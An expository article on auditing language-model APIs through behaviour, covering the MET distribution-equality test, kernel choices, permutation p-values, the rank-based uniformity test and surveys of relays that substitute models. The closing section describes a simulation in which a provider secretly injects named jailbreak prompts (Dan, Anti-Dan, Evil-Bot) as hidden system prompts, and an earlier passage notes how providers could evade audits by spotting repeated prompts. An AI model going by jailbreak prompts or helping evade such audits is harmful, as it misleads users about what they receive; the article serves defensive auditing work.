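# Telling language models apart by their behaviour: distribution equality tests and perturbation fingerprints

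## What it means to identify a language model from its behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most users don't have a copy of the program. They send prompts to an endpoint, an internet address where a company runs the model, and receive text in response. The company states which model it runs, but users can't inspect the program to check. Behavioural identification is the attempt to verify that statement, or to identify the model if nobody has said what it is, using only prompts and responses.

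Some methods test whether text samples from two models come from the same distribution. Later work tends to use the test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), abbreviated MET, as its baseline. Other methods build a fingerprint, a set of measurements used to recognise a model or its descendants. Some fingerprints record how a model's answers change after a small edit to the prompt.

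### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta lets anyone download, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a given prompt the model computes one number per token, the token's logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

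Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. The server draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of token is. If a model chooses among three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and drops to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100%. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

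Small uncertainties compound over a long answer. Even if the most likely token had a 90% chance at each of 50 steps, the answer made only of those tokens would appear about once in 200 tries. A user who sends the same prompt twice will therefore usually get two different texts from an unchanged model, so one mismatch is little evidence that the model has changed. A test should instead compare distributions over answers, which an outsider can observe only through samples.

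Comparing models by greedy decoding removes most of the randomness, but Gao and colleagues object that it checks only the most likely token at each step. A model that gives "Paris" a 51% chance produces the same greedy answer as one that gives it 99%, though users who sample from them will soon notice the difference.

### What can change between the weights and the endpoint

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Even when the weights are published, a user may receive something different, because an operator can change them or the system that runs them.

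Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its probabilities. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and put a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's message. A different chat template, the fixed markup that separates instructions, user messages and replies, also changes the text that the model reads. The operator also controls decoding settings, including temperature, length limits and, for models that reason before they answer, how much reasoning to allow. Finally, the operator can run a different model for every request or for only a fraction of them, which is called partial substitution.

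Companies do not always disclose optimisations that alter a model's output distribution. When Gao and colleagues audited nine providers of Llama models in the summer of 2024, only two disclosed any. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, the reuse of stored answers, and Together.ai mentioned quantization.

A request may also pass through a relay, a third-party service that forwards it to another company's endpoint, often at a lower price. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a relay decrypts each request before passing it on. It can therefore rewrite the instructions, pick another model or edit the reply. If a request passes through several relays, the user may see that something is wrong but be unable to tell which relay caused it.

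Much of this is ordinary business, though, since relays convert formats, cache replies, and fall back on another model when the customer has agreed to that. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a relay audit based on factual recall, says a good audit should tolerate differences in system prompts, temperature, output limits, retrieval wrappers (software that adds looked-up documents to a prompt) and serving backends. This is hard to achieve, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) found that changing configuration settings could make a relay fail the test even when the model stayed the same. Whether that failure counts as a mistake depends on what the user wanted to know.

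### Equality, identification and derivation

The narrowest question is whether the suspect model has the same output distribution as a reference model, a trusted copy of the model it claims to be. For example, a company that rents Llama 3.1 70B from a cloud provider might want to know whether it is getting the model Meta published. Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints this way and found that 11 had different output distributions from Meta's weights. The test doesn't show the cause of a difference, which could be quantization, a faulty decoding setting or another model.

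Identifying a language model from its behaviour means determining which known model it is. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends a short set of chosen queries and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, ran it on an endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5, and the closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model from another maker. This kind of identification can only succeed if the database contains the model being tested. In the simplest version of such a method, the tool reports the closest match even when the model isn't in the database.

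Derivation is the question of whether someone made the suspect from a particular earlier model. For example, the makers of the Hermes-3 models applied one fine-tuning recipe to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded which tool each model picks when several would do the same job. Each Hermes model's choices were closer to those of its own base than to those of the other Hermes models, so in this case the base model influenced tool choice more than the shared fine-tuning did.

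Model owners care most about whether another model was derived from theirs. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats fingerprinting as a form of copyright auditing. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 leak of the Miqu model on the sharing platform Hugging Face as a case of the unauthorised redistribution that owners want to detect. Liu and colleagues want a method to still recognise a model despite fine-tuning, quantization, prompt changes and even distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

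Equality and derivation tests can require different answers about the same model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B for only 42 optimisation steps, and their equality test detected the change more than half the time. That result is correct for an equality test, because the fine-tuned copy has a different output distribution, but a derivation method would be wrong to call the copy unrelated to Llama. For identification, the right answer depends on the database. If it contains only the original Llama, "Llama" is probably the best available answer. A method's error rate therefore means little unless we know which of these questions it was meant to answer.

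### Access to the suspect and access to the reference

Researchers classify methods by how much access to the model they require. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read the text that comes back. Grey-box access adds some internal information, most often token probabilities, which endpoints usually report as logarithms. White-box access gives the auditor the weights, and with them the hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes in turning a prompt into probabilities.

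Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note that users lack the weights and usually the output logits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied model substitution with the same limited access. Even where an endpoint reports probabilities, they are of limited use because the same weights give slightly different numbers on different hardware and software. The later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that this noise defeats checks that rely on log-probabilities.

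An auditor may have quite different access to the reference than to the suspect, and calling a method "black-box" can overlook this. The test by Zhu and colleagues needs only text from the suspect, but it scores that text with probabilities from the reference. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a stricter method, TRAP, as needing black-box access to the suspect and white-box access to the source model.

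If a model's weights are published, the auditor can download a copy and run it to get reference answers. For a closed model, the best reference is usually the maker's own endpoint, which helps in checking a reseller but not the maker. An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can use that endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

An official endpoint can also be an imperfect reference. Wu and colleagues wanted to turn reasoning off when comparing relays with the official versions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Opus returned a reasoning block anyway and Astra rejected the setting.

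### How often a method is wrong

Wu and colleagues also asked the official GPT-6 Astra endpoint the same 25 questions, five times each, in several separate data collections. Its score ranged from 95.2% to 99.2%. Some of that variation may come from real changes in the service, but sampling alone produces this kind of spread, so a test has to allow for it.

A standard equality test starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect and reference models have the same output distribution. The auditor measures the difference between samples of their outputs, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the test flags the suspect as different. Otherwise, the auditor has failed to detect a difference but has not shown that the distributions are the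 same.

Two rates describe such a test. The false-positive rate is how often it flags a model that is what its seller says it is; a threshold of 0.05 should hold this to about 5%. Power is how often it flags a real difference, at a stated false-positive rate. Power also depends on the kind of difference, so a test may catch nearly every swap to another maker's model but miss most cases of light quantization.

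Zhang and colleagues measured both rates on six endpoints they built, three honest and three that secretly ran another model. MET wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 4.67% of its decisions and missed a substitution in 18.67%, so its power was about 81%. LLMmap did better on the same endpoints, with rates of 3% and 5%.

Suppose an auditor runs MET once on each of 100 endpoints, of which 90 are honest and 10 are not. At those rates, the auditor should expect about 4 false accusations and 8 correct ones, so a third of the accusations would be wrong even though the false-positive rate is under 5%. If 50 of the endpoints were dishonest, only about one accusation in twenty would be wrong. The share of wrong accusations depends on how common cheating is, which is normally unknown.

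Fingerprints that test whether one model derives from another often produce a similarity score with no fixed threshold, and researchers tend to report the AUC (area under the curve) for them. The AUC is the chance that a random true match scores above a random non-match, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three descendants of a model score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three unrelated models score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The descendant scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a descendant and an unrelated model, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

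An auditor has to pick a threshold before accusing anyone. At 0.5, the method identifies two of the three descendants but wrongly flags one of the three unrelated models. At 0.75, it still identifies two descendants and flags no unrelated models. The AUC is 0.89 at either threshold because it covers all thresholds, including ones no careful auditor would use.

### The survey of resold access

*Real Money, Fake Models* is usually cited for the claim that substitution happens in practice. In its headline result, 45.83% of the 24 endpoints tested failed an identity check. Zhang and colleagues traced addresses in code released with papers at two 2024 conferences to 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The endpoints of these services appeared in 187 research papers. The identity check covered eight models at each of three services, which the team chose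 for popularity, public access and range of models. The measurements date from September to December 2025.

For 11 of the 24, LLMmap's closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it, at more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's distance.

The 11 are a mixed bag. Only four matched another maker's model: GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B at two services, GPT-4o-mini as Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat as Google's Gemma 2 9B. The other seven matched a sibling from the same maker, and the sibling was not always a downgrade. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini came out as the full GPT-5, which would be an odd way to save money. (Two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash came out as the newer 2.5 Flash, but one of those services charged about seven times the official price for it, so there the seller may have had a motive.)

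Even in the GPT-5 case, the identification is uncertain. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two suspect endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues concede that a nine-billion-parameter model should have scored much lower. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tasks, but it seems at least as likely that the endpoints ran a model missing from LLMmap's database, or sent only some requests to a weaker model. MET also found a difference at both endpoints, so the evidence that something had changed is stronger than the evidence for GLM-4-9B in particular.

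Gemini 2.5 Flash passed as the right model at all three services, but its accuracy there on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.82% at the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model but limited its reasoning.

So 45.83% is a fair description of 24 endpoints at three sellers but a poor estimate of how much of the market cheats. Zhang and colleagues say that even their 17 services may not represent the whole market. China's Ministry of State Security also warned on 8 June 2026 that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones, according to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report on the relay trade in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

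More recently, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed from the official ones for at least one of the two models at seven of the ten low-price relays and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These results only weakly suggest a link with price, since the p-value is 0.07 and the sample was not random. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints. Wu and colleagues did not try to identify the models behind the relays. They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model, and seven pairs gained or lost a flag for differing from the official answers. Because they ran no matching retest of the official endpoints against themselves, it is unclear how many of the seven reflect a change at the relay and how many are noise.

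## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution

An equality test measures how much samples from the same model differ by chance, which the retest of the relays did not do. The auditor sets the false-positive rate in advance and doesn't need a list of models that the seller might have substituted, so an endpoint can fail the test even if it runs a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

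Most users sample from a model, so a change anywhere in its output distribution can affect their results. Gao and colleagues object to the usual outside check, which compares an endpoint's accuracy on multiple-choice or short-answer questions with the accuracy the model should have. Such questions have little in common with the long answers, code and dialogue that many people pay for, and accuracy can be measured only on tasks that software can mark. A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the right model would be stronger evidence than any statistical test, but the provider has to cooperate. The proofs are also slow. One system that Gao and colleagues cite took 41 minutes per prediction for an image model with 68 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

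### Two samples and a null hypothesis

To run MET, the auditor chooses m prompts that represent the task of interest and assigns each a probability, which gives the prompt distribution π. The auditor also sets a maximum completion length of L tokens. To collect one observation, the auditor draws a prompt x from π, sends it to a model and records the completion y. The auditor collects N such pairs from the reference and N from the suspect, with the same decoding settings.

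Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference answers prompt x with completion y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the suspect. The hypotheses are:

$$H_0:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all } x, y \qquad H_1:\ \text{they differ for some } x, y$$

The null hypothesis covers only prompts that π can produce, so an endpoint can pass on one task and fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues ran MET on their 24 resold endpoints, it rejected equality at 11 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and at 16 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on AIME at all three resellers, although its accuracy on medical questions at those resellers was less than half the official figure, so an auditor who cares about medical answers should test with medical prompts.

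Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10^255 different completions of 50 tokens. No auditor can estimate the probability of each one, so the test has to compare simpler summaries of the samples.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

MET takes its summary from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, who developed it for data of any kind, including strings and graphs. It requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two outputs are. If both samples come from the same distribution, an output from one sample should on average resemble the outputs in the other sample as much as those in its own. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far this fails:

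$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}\,[k(w,w')]-2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(z,w)]$$

Here z and z′ are independent outputs of the reference, w and w′ are independent outputs of the suspect, and 𝔼 is the average over random draws. The first two terms are the average similarity between two outputs of the same model, and the last is twice the average similarity between outputs of different models.

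The name comes from an equivalent definition. Each function in a given class turns an output into a number, and MMD is based on the function whose average differs most between the two distributions. Gretton and colleagues use "MMD" for that largest difference, while Gao and colleagues use it for the square, which the formula above gives.

MET compares only completions of the same prompt, and counts the similarity between completions of different prompts as zero. With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt from each model, each prompt contributes 45 pairs within the reference sample, 45 within the suspect sample and 100 between them.

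The auditor doesn't know the true averages and estimates them from the samples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)\Big]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,w_j)$$

The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j, which compare an output with itself. These pairs are always perfectly similar, so including them would make each sample look more uniform than its model is. Suppose two identical models give answers that are on average 50% similar, and the auditor takes four answers from each. With the self-pairs, the similarity within each sample averages 62.5%, and the estimated MMD averages 0.25, although the true value is zero. Without them, the estimate is unbiased, or right on average. It can therefore be slightly negative when the models are the same, even though a squared distance can't be negative.

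### From a distance to a p-value

Gao and colleagues recommend a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. They call it the Hamming kernel because it is closely related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. MET pads completions shorter than L on the right with a special token. Dividing the count by L gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

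Suppose an auditor sends the same prompt to each model four times. The reference answers "a b" every time and the suspect answers "a c" every time, where each letter is a token. Completions within a sample are identical, so both within-sample averages are 1. Completions from different samples agree only on the first token, so the between-sample average is 1/2. The estimated MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 1.

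To judge whether 1 is large, a permutation test pools all eight completions and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "suspect" carry no information, so all 70 splits were equally likely.

| How the completions fall | Number of splits | Estimated MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has four of one kind | 2 | 1 |
| Each group has three of one kind and one of the other | 32 | 0.125 |
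| Each group has two of each kind | 36 | −0.167 |

Only the actual split and its mirror image, in which the groups swap names, reach the observed value. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three completions from each model there are only 20 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10, and the result can't be significant at 0.05 however different the models are.

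Hundreds of completions can be split in too many ways to try them all, so software tries a random selection. In MET's published algorithm, the p-value is the share of random shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this share is slightly too small as a p-value. If b of M shuffles reach the observed value, they recommend (b + 1)/(M + 1), which is exact if no shuffle repeats another or the original arrangement, and slightly too large otherwise. With a rule that rejects at or below 0.05, the plain share has a false-positive rate of about 5.9% with 100 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000, instead of 5%.

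This hardly matters for a single endpoint, but it can matter for an auditor who checks many. The plain share can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for the number of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the auditor can also fix the problem by counting the original arrangement as one of the shuffles.

The other way to get a p-value is to compare the reference with itself. The auditor draws two fresh samples from the reference many times, computing their MMD each time. The p-value is the share of these MMDs that are at least as large as the one observed for the suspect. Gao and colleagues used this procedure, with 1,000 repetitions, for their main results. It suits an auditor who has the weights and can easily generate more text. An auditor who pays for each reference answer would do better to reshuffle the answers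 already collected. Gao and colleagues found that this permutation method gave similar power on two models, although they ran only 20 trials per setting with 100 shuffles each.

Both procedures assume the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption fails if the endpoint changes during collection or returns stored answers to repeated prompts.

### What the choice of kernel changes

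The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If software can mark the answers, the auditor could compare only whether each answer is correct, but the test would then detect only changes in accuracy. With a universal kernel, any difference between the two distributions makes the MMD greater than zero. Gao and colleagues tried two universal kernels.

The one-hot kernel scores 1 if two completions are exactly the same and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt, the MMD then has a simple form, which Gretton and colleagues derive for any variable with finitely many values:

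$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{one-hot}}=\sum_{y}\big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)^2$$

This can in principle detect any difference, but the estimate depends on exact duplicates, and long sampled texts rarely repeat. Suppose two completions of the same prompt from the same model have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A sample with ten completions for each of 25 prompts contains 1,125 same-prompt pairs, so the auditor would expect about one match in every nine such samples. If no completions match, the estimated MMD is zero for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test can't reject the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

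The results fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B with a 4-bit version of itself on passages from Wikipedia. The Hamming test detected the change in 93% of trials and the one-hot test in 5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the one-hot test's detection rate rose to 77% and the Hamming test's to 100%. Models probably repeat an output more often when they complete a short piece of code than when they continue an encyclopedia article.

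The all-substrings kernel counts every run of tokens that two completions share, of any length and at any position. It is also universal, and it counts partial matches, so it doesn't depend on duplicate completions. But it was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues cut their trials for it from 100 to 20, and it had less power than the Hamming kernel in most comparisons.

Hamming similarity also gives partial credit, at far less cost. It works because of what it averages over. For one prompt, let P_i(v) be the probability that the reference has token v at position i, and Q_i(v) the same for the suspect. Then:

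$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{Hamming}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\big(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

The test compares token frequencies at each position, which we can start to estimate from ten completions even if no two are alike. It also detects changes in probability that greedy decoding misses. If one model answers "Paris" 51% of the time and another 99% of the time, and both otherwise answer "Lyon", greedy decoding returns "Paris" from both, but the MMD between them is 0.48² + 0.48², or about 0.46.

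A weakness of the Hamming kernel is that it compares texts position by position. If one answer starts with an extra word, everything after that word shifts by one place, and the two texts may not match anywhere. The Levenshtein distance would handle the shift because it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Gao and colleagues tried a kernel that falls exponentially with this distance, but its power against the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B was only 15%, probably because the exponential falls so quickly. Two completions 20 edits apart get a similarity of about two billionths, so in practice this kernel also gives non-negligible similarity only to near-duplicates.

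### Differences that the Hamming kernel misses

Suppose the reference answers a question with "a b" or "c d", and the suspect answers with "a d" or "c b", each half the time. The models never give the same answer, and the one-hot MMD between them is 1. But in both models the first token is equally likely to be "a" or "c", and the second is equally likely to be "b" or "d". Every term in the Hamming formula is therefore zero, so the Hamming MMD is zero, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

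The missed difference can matter to a user. If "a b" means "yes, allowed" and "c d" means "no, forbidden", the suspect outputs "yes, forbidden" or "no, allowed", and the Hamming test can't distinguish it from the reference. More generally, the test misses changes in how tokens at different positions depend on one another, unless those changes also alter the token frequencies at some position.

Real changes to a model usually alter them. The exception in the simulations was a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The Hamming test gained power only slowly there as the sample grew, while other tests eventually detected the change every time. Gao and colleagues infer that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel captures poorly.

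A universal kernel removes the blind spot but can't guarantee that a test will detect a difference at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to adapt to language models. Suppose a provider stores 62,500 of a model's answers to a prompt, then switches the model off and serves answers from the store at random. An auditor who draws 250 of them will see no repeats about 61% of the time. When there are no repeats, the auditor has 250 genuine, independent answers from the real model, so no test can reveal that it has been switched off.

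A similar effect may have influenced the 16-bit result. Gao and colleagues drew the completions for each trial, with replacement, from stored pools of 15,000 per prompt for the full-precision model and 5,000 per prompt for each altered version. In the largest simulations, with about 100 draws per prompt, the smaller pool gives about one repeated pair per prompt and the larger pool about a third of one. Tests based on exact duplicates could detect this difference even if the two models were identical. The headline power of the Hamming test is unaffected because repeats are too rare to matter with ten draws per prompt.

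### Power in simulations

That headline figure, a median power of 77.4%, comes from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues knew which models had been altered. They used five models: Mistral 7B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 (B stands for billions of weights). Each full-precision model served as the reference, and the suspects were the same model at three lower precisions and with a watermark. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text later.

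Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue the first 100 characters of Wikipedia passages in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. They used 25 prompts at a time and sampled about ten completions per prompt from each model, at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long. They ran 100 trials for each comparison and repeated everything with ten different sets of prompts.

At a threshold of 0.05, the Hamming test wrongly flagged the unchanged model in 4% to 7% of trials, close to the intended 5%. Its power ranged from under 10% to 100%, depending on the model and the change, so 77.4% does not reliably predict its power in a particular case.

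Gao and colleagues varied completion length from 1 to 50 tokens, using 250 completions from each model. The one-hot test and two classical tests for counts gained slightly in power up to about five tokens, then lost most of it because exact matches became rare. The Hamming and all-substrings tests lost much less power. Adding prompts increased power, as long as the auditor still collected ten completions for each prompt.

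Better access to the reference model brought limited gains. An auditor who has the weights can generate far more reference text than suspect text, but going from 250 to 10,000 reference completions raised power only slightly when the suspect sample stayed at 250. The auditor can also use the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the suspect's completions. The best tests that did so had more power than MET with fewer than 1,000 samples but less with more. In theory, extra information shouldn't reduce power. Gao and colleagues suspect the loss came from a shortcut they took, evaluating probabilities only for completions that occurred, which may have biased the result.

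MET loses power when the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. This happens because endpoints often return finished text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, and different models divide text differently. For the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, comparing characters lowered power from 93% to 38%. Much of the loss probably occurs because a word of a different length shifts every later character. Using five times as many samples raised power to 100%.

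The estimated MMD can also roughly measure how different two models are. Gao and colleagues used it to compare 13 models. Models from the same family were usually closer to each other than models of the same size from different families, although some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart.

### The audit of summer 2024

Between 4 July and 27 August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied MET to 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that each offered one of four Llama models. Meta's published weights give slightly different distributions at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and both are common ways to run a model, so Gao and colleagues passed an endpoint if it matched either reference distribution.

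They tested each endpoint against both references and rejected equality only if both p-values fell below the threshold α. This keeps the false-positive rate under control. If the endpoint really runs the 32-bit weights, the chance that both tests reject is no larger than the chance that the 32-bit test alone rejects, which is at most α:

$$\Pr(p_{32}<\alpha \text{ and } p_{16}<\alpha)\ \le\ \Pr(p_{32}<\alpha)\ \le\ \alpha$$

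The same argument applies to the 16-bit weights. But the test now has less power, because a suspect has to differ detectably from two references. Under this rule the test never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, so a pass for that model didn't rule out 8-bit quantization.

The two references may also have been further apart than the rule suggests. On HumanEval, the 32-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems and the 16-bit version only 39%, so an endpoint could pass by matching the weaker reference. A gap that large is surprising for such a small change in precision, and Gao and colleagues don't explain it.

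Gao and colleagues tested all 31 endpoints on the Wikipedia task. They also tested those serving the two 8B models on HumanEval and UltraChat, a set of chatbot instructions, with completions of up to 250 tokens. The significance threshold was 0.01, divided by three for endpoints given three tests. To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repetitions rejected equality. This mattered because on HumanEval the test rejected the 32-bit weights of Llama-3.1 8B themselves 10% of the time, well above the intended 1%.

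Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, all four at Amazon Bedrock, two of four at Groq and one of four at Fireworks AI. The 15 endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together.ai, Replicate and Anyscale passed. The failure of Amazon's Llama-3 70B is doubtful. The test rejected it in 58% of repetitions, while Replicate's version of the same model passed with 48%. But another table in the paper, which shows the tasks separately, marks Replicate's endpoint as the failure and Amazon's as a pass.

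Together AI passed the test in every case, although it had disclosed that it used quantization. Either the quantization was too mild to matter or the test didn't detect it. Percy Liang, one of the three people who ran the audit, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

Running all three tests cost less than $2 at the most expensive endpoint, Azure's Llama-3 70B ($0.14 for Wikipedia, $0.83 for HumanEval and $0.93 for UltraChat), and less than two cents at the cheapest.

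Some of the deviations were large. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity's answers also varied less than those from Meta's weights. When asked to continue a reference to a book of interviews about horror films, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year in all three completions printed in the paper, while Meta's weights gave a different continuation each time. One possible cause is that Perplexity sampled at a temperature below the requested value of 1.

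A failed test also doesn't mean that the answers are worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between versions of the 8B models with the absolute difference in their HumanEval accuracy, and found that the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in that difference. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6% of the problems, against 67% for the 32-bit reference. But Fireworks AI's version failed MET in every repetition on the same problems and solved 68%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a large MMD should prompt someone to read the answers, which seems about right for tasks that software can't mark.

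The comparison also depended on a guess about the hidden text that the companies added to prompts. Llama-3.1's standard chat template includes the current date, but the prompt token counts the companies reported fit the older Llama-3 template instead, so Gao and colleagues used the older one for their reference. A wrong guess could have made an endpoint fail the test even if it served the correct model, as other hidden instructions can.

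By October 2024, Together AI had adopted the template with the date. It had also split its service into "reference", "turbo" and "lite" endpoints after the team collected some of its samples, and Anyscale had withdrawn its endpoints. The audit's passes and failures therefore apply only to one summer, and shouldn't guide anyone choosing a provider now.

Later monitoring suggests that such results go out of date quickly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, stating that in January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for a 7B Mistral model to a different 14B one. An auditor could rerun MET to catch such changes,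 but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that running it every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for a method that reads the probabilities of a single token.

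## Equality tests on token ranks, tool choices and repeated checks

MET needs about ten answers to each prompt, and a provider that receives the same prompt ten times may guess that someone is testing it. The provider could then forward those requests to the genuine model or return stored answers. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test (RUT) to need only one answer per prompt from the provider.

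### One answer per prompt

To run RUT, the auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the suspect once and collects 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the claimed model, the reference model. The auditor turns every answer into a single number, its log-rank score. Each token in the answer has a rank based on the reference model's probabilities at that step, with 1 for the most likely token in the vocabulary, 2 for the second most likely, and so on. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. An answer made only of most likely tokens scores 0, and more surprising answers score higher. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including the answer's log-probability, and log-rank separated models best.

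Next, the auditor finds where the suspect's answer falls among the reference answers to the same prompt:

$$r=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{\text{reference scores below } s\}+U\cdot\#\{\text{reference scores equal to } s\}\Big)$$

Here s is the score of the suspect's answer, m is the number of reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The result r is a percentile on a scale from 0 to 1.

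Suppose the reference has three possible answers to a prompt, each one token long:

| Answer | Score | Frequency in the reference | Percentile | Frequency in an altered suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0 | 60% | 0 to 0.6 | 80% |
| "sure" | 0.69 | 30% | 0.6 to 0.9 | 15% |
| "maybe" | 1.10 | 10% | 0.9 to 1 | 5% |

If the suspect matches the reference, 60% of its percentiles fall in the first 60% of the scale, 30% in the next 30%, and 10% in the last 10%. Random tie-breaking spreads them evenly within each range, so the percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The altered suspect outputs "yes" too often, so 80% of its percentiles fall in the first 60% of the scale.

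The same argument holds for any prompt, whatever its possible answers and their scores. The auditor can therefore pool percentiles from 100 different prompts and test whether they look uniform, even though each prompt contributes only one. (With a finite number of reference answers the percentiles are only approximately uniform, but with 100 the error is small.)

For that last step RUT uses the Cramér–von Mises test, which sorts the n percentiles and compares them with n evenly spaced points:

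$$\omega^2=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile. With four prompts, the evenly spaced points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the percentiles are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the statistic is about 0.61. The 5% significance threshold is about 0.46 in large samples and slightly lower in small ones, so the test rejects equality. If 100 prompts all behaved like the one in the table, the altered suspect's statistic would average about 1.5.

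RUT also misses some differences between models because it reduces each answer to one number. A two-token answer whose tokens rank first and second has the same score as one whose tokens rank second and first, so a suspect model could swap the frequencies of those two answers without changing any score distribution. Differences can also cancel across prompts. If the suspect's percentiles all fall below 0.5 on half of the prompts and above 0.5 on the other half, the pooled percentiles still look uniform.

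### Hidden jailbreak prompts and ordinary queries

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly adds one to users' requests as a system prompt. They used three known jailbreaks (Dan, Anti-Dan and Evil-Bot) on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They varied the fraction of requests that included the jailbreak from 0 to 1 and measured how the power of each test changed.

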